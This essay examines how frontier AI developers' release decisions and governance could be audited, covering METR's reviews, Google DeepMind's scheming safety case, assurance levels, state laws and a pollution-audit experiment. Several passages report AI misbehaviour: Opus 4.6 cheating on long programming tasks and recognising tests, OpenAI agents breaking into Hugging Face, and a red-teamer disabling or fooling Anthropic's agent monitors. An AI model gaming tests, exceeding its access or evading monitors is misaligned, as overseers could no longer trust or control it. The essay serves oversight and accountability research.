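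An auditor could list every change that Opus 4.6 made to the testing software, pick a sample, and ask the engineers who accepted those changes to explain what each one does. Someone could also rerun the most important tests on a copy of the software that the model never changed. METR recommends using several language models for important reviews and having people check their judgments, so that the result doesn't depend on what one model fails to notice.

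### METR's verdict on the risk report

The report Anthropic published after the launch is about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received an unredacted version on 11 February and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought parts of the reasoning were weak.

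METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 could tell when it was being tested. Good behaviour in an obviously artificial scenario is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this enough. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, although METR says the comparison isn't rigorous. Such cheating is far less serious than sabotage, but METR took it as a sign that other bad behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

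METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence on the day of a release, so METR's agreement doesn't show whether Anthropic knew enough when it launched the model. A review that starts after a launch also can't prevent that launch.

The challenge had some influence. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Readers can therefore see what the review changed, which they can't do with most published audits.

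A nondisclosure agreement limited METR's independence by letting Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic used the agreement only to have METR reword one minor point. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR still wants to remove the veto, and an auditor should too, because the possibility of one could make a reviewer more cautious.

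### Who can block a release?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks for these decisions. The table draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The entry for Anthropic's final decision describes the procedure for Opus 4.6.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge | Alignment Stress Testing team | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Review of a safety case if a model reaches a critical capability level |
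| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | A corporate governance body |
| Who else can stop a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, where the policy requires them to approve a risk report | The board, including its safety committee | The framework leaves the decision to the governance body |
| How staff can object | An anonymous channel and informal inquiries | A policy on raising concerns | Google's general reporting channels |

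OpenAI gives outsiders the clearest power to intervene. In October 2025 it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its board's safety committee could halt a release even when the release would be allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

A board can block a release only if it knows about it beforehand. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board when she said this, was disappointed that Toner kept returning to such issues. An auditor would check when directors received the test results for recent models and whether they still had time to act on them.

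Employees usually know about problems before directors do. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from those terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

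A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier AI developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and forbids retaliation against them. The law may be less help to the many Google DeepMind staff who work in London.

Anthropic's own policy goes somewhat further. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that in February it expanded its reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, which is useful for someone who has a doubt but isn't ready to accuse anybody. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note that an outside party also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Such a check could confirm that the stress-testing team submitted its criticism of a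 model's test results on time, even if nobody paid attention to it.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this combination.

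Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to challenge a Google DeepMind safety case, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end.

Barrett and colleagues found the scope of Google DeepMind's safety case unclear. It covers "internal deployment" but doesn't specify which teams would use the model or for what. That could mean a few researchers, or it could include Google's roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

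The case also relies on human oversight. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. But the case doesn't specify who would watch the model or how. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can review, and that reviewers are subject to automation bias and time pressure.

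They also looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. A model might deliberately get a bad change past normal checks, as people did by accident in these cases.

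The CrowdStrike example is persuasive, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of Barrett and colleagues' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significantly harming humanity, and by that standard even the CrowdStrike outage might not count. The dispute is partly about what "severe harm" means, which the safety case should have defined.

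Barrett and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind's case for lacking organisational evidence, and their criticism applies well beyond this one model. The case offered evidence about the model's behaviour in tests, but none about whether staff follow the oversight procedures or what happens when somebody reports a problem. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, a company has to provide evidence about how it develops, checks and manages a product, as well as test results.

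The review has limits too. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard appropriate for a high-stakes deployment, although it may have been only a research exercise. They also had so little access that they couldn't tell whether missing evidence didn't exist or Google DeepMind hadn't published it. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that companies may publish fewer safety cases if doing so attracts more criticism than keeping them private.

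### How much time do testers get?

Four person-months is a modest amount of work for a safety case, but a developer rushing to launch a model may not want to wait three months. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

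Automation is a reasonable answer where a computer can grade the results. It's less convincing for red-teaming, because experts trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model often need time to work out how. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week for its biological red-teaming of Opus 4.6.

Rushed testing tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a tester who runs out of time before finding a dangerous capability has nothing to report. Patent examiners with fewer hours granted more patents for a similar reason.

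One of Anthropic's trials suggests that time can matter a lot. Anthropic asked scientists with doctorates to write, with a model's help, a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. It then counted the critical errors, where a low count would be alarming.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
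| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor on these figures, but the scientists who used it had one day less. Errors fall steadily as the time allowed increases, so we can't tell from the trial which model is more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the results.

Anthropic had also changed the average error count below which a result would be an important warning sign, lowering it from 4.5 to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either threshold. An auditor should still examine who proposed the change and when, because the new threshold makes it harder for a future model to trigger a warning.

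A company can sometimes allow more time for testing without delaying a launch. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline in its policy, and that some tests hadn't used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It considered the risk minimal, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. But a longer interval lets a model change more between tests, and models are now improving faster. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

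### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed this commitment.

Williams and Freund summarise the company's reasons. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could overtake it and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also given Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

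The admission about motives matters to anyone auditing a release because the people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for a company that could lose a great deal if they said yes. The motive to say no was probably weak for the AI R&D-4 decision on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already prepared to meet both requirements. It would be much stronger for a threshold that required safeguards the company couldn't yet build.

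Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Williams and Freund worry that the company has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others will use its example as an excuse. But they point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since April 2025. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

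That is a fair argument for changing the policy, but it doesn't make the new one strong. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some of its planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. These reports go further than the system card for Opus 4.6 because they assess the company's overall risk and explain why it decided to proceed.

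The new policy also dropped the question that the 16 employees had answered, which was whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The threshold is now whether AI could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This is probably a better measure of danger, but it's also a higher bar, which the previous policy had used to define the level above AI R&D-4.

At first, the new policy required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic had heavily redacted a report on an extremely capable model. In April the company gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. An auditor would check whether the trust has used these powers and whether a review it requested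 could finish before a release.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and ABC News reports that the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied by January.

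In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that a company that behaves responsibly can push its competitors to do the same, and that this works best when the company is ahead of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company also pushes the others to go faster, and he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to make up for that.

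Other critics doubt that the delay achieves much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during it, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, while Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer severely inadequate.

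Lifland's estimate and Amodei's stated purpose are compatible. A six-week delay could be long enough to fix a security weakness before training starts and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei has offered the delay as evidence of both caution and a slower race, but it is better evidence of caution.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the delay, Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei has since proposed that governments be able to block both public releases and the internal use of dangerous models. Lifland supports this, although he expects officials to face the same contested judgments companies face now.

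A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing", since Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages. An auditor with access to the company could check schedules written before the decision to see whether a run had been due to start in November, and computing records to see what the computers were used for instead. The auditor would also look for a written standard for security and alignment that the company must meet in January, and ask whether anyone besides Amodei can decide that the company has failed to meet it.

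## How could an auditor examine a whole AI company?

An auditor would need Anthropic's schedules and computing records to check whether the company really delayed a training run. Most outside assessors see neither, because they have to rely on public information and publicly available products. An audit of the whole company would also examine its procedures, its decisions and the models it uses only internally.

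### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model through an interface; organisation chart; written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
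| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
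| 4: very high | Permanent | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very rough guesses, and the dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that companies and funders would soon invest heavily in the necessary tools.

A level 1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents. A level 2 audit can also find sloppy safety work and test results the company picked because they looked good. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment and corner-cutting. A level 4 audit should be reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors. Verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require this level.

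Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that level 1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has a stake in the argument. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

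### Checking that a company followed its release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions a model must meet before its developer deploys it. Suppose a company's policy requires a safety committee to approve the test results before each release, and the company claims the committee did so for its newest model.

At level 1, the auditor receives the policy, an organisation chart, a list of key staff and a signed statement that the committee approved the release. The auditor also asks a few senior people who reports to whom. This could reveal that the committee doesn't appear on the chart, or that its chair also runs the product team. But the auditor has to take the company's word that the committee met.

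At level 2, the auditor asks for the minutes, the completed checklist and the log of concerns staff escalated, then compares their dates with the date customers first got access. The auditor also interviews the committee members and, separately, the engineers who ran the tests, to find out how the company made the decision in practice. If the checklist is dated two days before the launch but an engineer remembers finishing a test the morning after the launch, somebody approved the test's result before the test was finished.

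Auditors at this level would also rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. Otherwise, they might not notice if the committee had approved a version with stricter filters than the released one.

Level 2 still depends on sampling. If a company made 40 deployment decisions in a year and skipped the gate for four of them, an auditor who checked ten at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all four. The list of decisions should come from deployment records, because a list of public launches would leave out models that only employees use.

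At level 3, the auditor follows the decision as staff make it, by reading the messages beforehand, attending the meeting, and seeing whether anyone raises a doubt and how the chair responds. Auditors would also assess the safety culture across departments. The certification they issue would lapse automatically after a material change, such as a new committee or a rewritten policy.

Brundage and colleagues think level 3 is at least very difficult today. Much of the difficulty is technical, since nobody yet has a dependable way to account for all of a company's computing power. But a company could let auditors attend release meetings sooner, because that needs no new technology. An auditor who attends for years may start to sympathise with the staff, but an oversight body could inspect the audit itself.

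At Level 4, auditors assume that the company could stage both the minutes and the meeting. Several audit teams, chosen independently of each other, would visit without warning and use tamper-evident records to check which model was running on which computers. Employees could earn a reward for revealing computing power the company had hidden.

### An internal audit department

A company can also employ permanent auditors, who stay after outside auditors leave. In 2024 Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue that internal audit could cover the organisational risks that model tests miss. He also warned that audits could slow down releases, that few people have the technical knowledge, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Gomez and colleagues develop his proposal, setting out what such a department would audit, who would do the work, how often,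 and with what access.

An auditor would start from the company's risks. A chief audit executive ranks these and proposes a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. The plan can cover models, the systems around them and governance, so auditors have to divide their time between audits as different as who can overrule the safety team and how well a chatbot's filters work.

In-house auditors know the company well and can examine sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. A hired firm can start quickly and compare the company with others. But it knows less about the company's systems and culture, and it may also be selling the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which the chief audit executive is an employee who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most secret documents from them. The main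 drawback is that insiders and outsiders may each think the other is responsible for following up a finding.

Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate ones every one to two years, and low-risk ones every two to three years. That schedule is slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly one release in three.

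Governance findings stay current longer than findings about models, because a company changes its reporting lines and decision rights less often than its models. But they can still go out of date quickly. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and in February 2026 it replaced the policy that governed its releases. A finding from January 2026 about how staff applied the old policy's thresholds would have been out of date within weeks.

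A yearly schedule therefore needs exceptions. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months, adding audits after an incident, and running continuous automated checks on controls such as logging. The automated checks would save staff from repeatedly answering the same requests, but someone would also have to audit the tools that run them.

How much access the auditors need depends on what they are auditing. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

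| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | A sound plan, and any serious audit of governance |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | The ability to judge whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walk-throughs, incident records | Evidence of whether staff follow the procedures |
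| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results | Direct evidence of how models and systems behave |

An auditor examining governance needs operational information but not model weights, which are the most dangerous thing to leak. Companies may be almost as reluctant to share operational information as weights, because it shows where staff take shortcuts. Without it, an auditor who sees only organization charts and policies can tell who is supposed to approve a release, but not whether the written procedure is sound or whether anyone follows it.

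### Access, secrecy and independence

An auditor with more access can reach firmer conclusions but can also leak more confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where selected people read confidential files in a closed environment. Auditors could also work on the company's premises or on laptops the company monitors. Leaks are harder to prevent when several competitors use the same auditor, because a person who knows one company's secrets may spend the next month at its rival.

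METR, which has assessed several AI companies, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. In its *Updates*, METR says it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

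Encryption can help auditors test models. Evaluators have usually had to show the company their test questions or persuade it to hand over the model's weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" method that runs the model on the test questions inside a sealed computing environment, so neither side sees the other's secrets. AVERI used it to test a small Gemini model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the parties couldn't inspect all the code, that Google's own services helped to verify the environment, and that nobody published a score. The method also can't protect secrets in interviews, because the auditor has to hear the engineer's answers.

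Audit rules also have to balance independence against knowledge. Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company and have everyone else disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and they don't want an audit firm to depend on a single client for much of its revenue.

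Brundage has also suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research. A later section covers the evidence on auditors paid by the organisations they audit. Brundage and colleagues don't consider an internal audit department independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself, but they think audits complement a company's internal safety work. For example, an internal department could gather records all year that an outside auditor then samples.

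If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. A company that refused to share the committee's minutes would then have trouble getting a clean report on its release gate.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the closest thing so far to an outside examination of whole AI companies. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. Periodic assessment suits this risk because a company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

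Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which didn't need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required company approval of METR's reports.

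METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The best organisational evidence came from a separate project at Anthropic that fed into the assessment. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher's notes and brainstorming weren't monitored, and METR thinks monitoring them would have exposed the plan almost immediately. Current models do much of their planning in writing that a monitor can read, so METR expects it to be far harder for them to defeat the monitors.

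This is a test of operating effectiveness, like planting errors in a reviewer's queue, and it is much more informative than a description of the monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which METR published in October. An auditor should include the people who receive the monitors' alerts in such a test and work out their coverage ratio, because an alert achieves little if nobody has time to read it.

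METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

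I think the silent exit is the most serious of these limits. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers would have had no reason to suspect a problem. But METR might not have persuaded four competitors to take part without offering that option.

METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relationships with the companies. It gets most of its income from donors and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. So banning payments from auditees would not be enough to make an auditor independent, because an auditor who can work only by invitation still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

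The pilot falls between levels 1 and 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It looked beyond a single model and used a good deal of confidential information, but it relied on the companies' own statements for important points, such as whether they had trained their models to produce reasoning that only looks legible. METR doesn't describe using minutes and checklists to trace release decisions. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

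### How far practice had come by December 2026

In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about frontier AI developers' governance as a whole, although outsiders tested particular models and certifiers checked information security. A year later, no frontier AI developer appears to have announced an internal audit department of the kind they describe, though a company could have one without publicising it. No developer appears to have announced a completed level 2 audit either, although Brundage and colleagues had expected such audits to be feasible by mid-2026.

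Parts of a level 2 audit already exist. An outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. Outside reviewers also publish critical conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that this part didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report and piloted a risk assessment with Amazon, as it had already done with other companies.

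The audited company can still keep outsiders away from important questions. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, according to MINT Research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes that outsiders examine this, including every significant change a developer makes during training, what prompted it, and what staff did about warning signs. Corrections may look reasonable individually but together teach a model to hide its reasoning. An auditor could find this pattern only by reading the decisions in sequence.

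### What the law requires

California and New York require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Shortly before Illinois passed its own law, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

California passed two more laws in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Those audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so they could include much of what an audit of people and processes examines. The provisions Xinhua describes regulate who may audit but don't require developers to hire an auditor.

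An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent party for an annual compliance audit. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and companies must publish a summary of the result.

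*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. This gives auditors clear criteria, but a company can make its audit easier to pass by promising less. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy turned some of its planned protections into recommendations for the whole industry. If Anthropic lacked those protections, an auditor who checked only compliance couldn't report a breach.

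According to AVERI, Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code also requires assurance about how a company manages its most serious risks, but Gomez and colleagues note that the company can decide who provides that assurance and how it is structured. A developer could therefore have outsiders test its models but have only its own staff examine its managers.

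OpenAI supported both of California's September laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because it expects them to add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards are still developing. That is a reasonable worry for a company that might have to satisfy several auditors with different criteria, but a shared standard would address it better than having no audits.

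Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. For a developer that only just meets the Illinois threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of its annual revenue. Finding auditors may be harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that reliable tests of what assessors want to measure remain notoriously difficult to build. Brundage and colleagues consider a rapid increase in the number of auditors one of the field's most urgent needs. From 2028 every developer above the threshold will need an auditor each year, and those auditors will come from the same small group of specialists that the developers recruit.

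## Do audits of organisations change what they do?

From 2028, the Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had long hired their own pollution auditors. In 2009, economists began testing what happens there if somebody else picks and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are probably the strongest evidence so far that the design of an audit affects both the auditor's honesty and the audited organisation's behaviour.

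### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

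Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. So many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new audit arrangement. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

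A 20% chance of a re-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each visit has that chance independently, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has about an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new one.

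Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The number of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly either, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

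The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants just over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the old arrangement had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. The study lasted two years, which may be too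 short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment worked because somebody could go back and measure the same chimney. Some evidence about people and processes can also be checked again. A second auditor can pull the same software logs, check the date on a release checklist, or reread the 60 letters that the first auditor sampled at the imaginary insurer.

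Judgement is harder to re-check. If an auditor concludes that a safety committee took an engineer's objection seriously, a second auditor can't go back and observe the meeting, and two honest auditors could read the same minutes differently. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the second opinion would be a mistake, because they would learn to predict that opinion instead of forming their own. It would be better to re-check the facts the judgement rests on, such as whether the auditor interviewed the engineer and whether the committee received the objection before it voted. A second team could still judge the evidence for itself, as long as a disagreement led to a discussion and not a fine.

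Random assignment also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study. Only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier AI developer, and some of their staff have worked for such developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. They also note that a few large, well-known auditors have more reputation to lose, but that recent American experience with financial auditing and credit ratings shows reputation alone isn't enough.

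Central payment should be easier to copy. Governments could charge AI developers a levy and pay the auditors from it. That would go further than the rule Brundage has suggested, under which companies pay their auditors but don't select them.

The regulator's role may be the hardest part to reproduce. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, Gujarat's regulator approved the changes under study and was part of the study team. It could also cut off a factory's electricity. An accurate AI audit might change very little if the report goes to an agency without comparable powers.

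### Power's critique

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing is a ritual. He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

He argues that most organisations are too complicated for an outsider to inspect directly, so auditors examine the organisation's own system of control. Managers learn what auditors look for and build systems that produce tidy evidence, such as signed forms and performance targets. The auditor finds everything in order, and the clean report reassures people who can't judge the work themselves. If the organisation fails anyway, critics usually demand more auditing, so the failure rarely discredits the practice.

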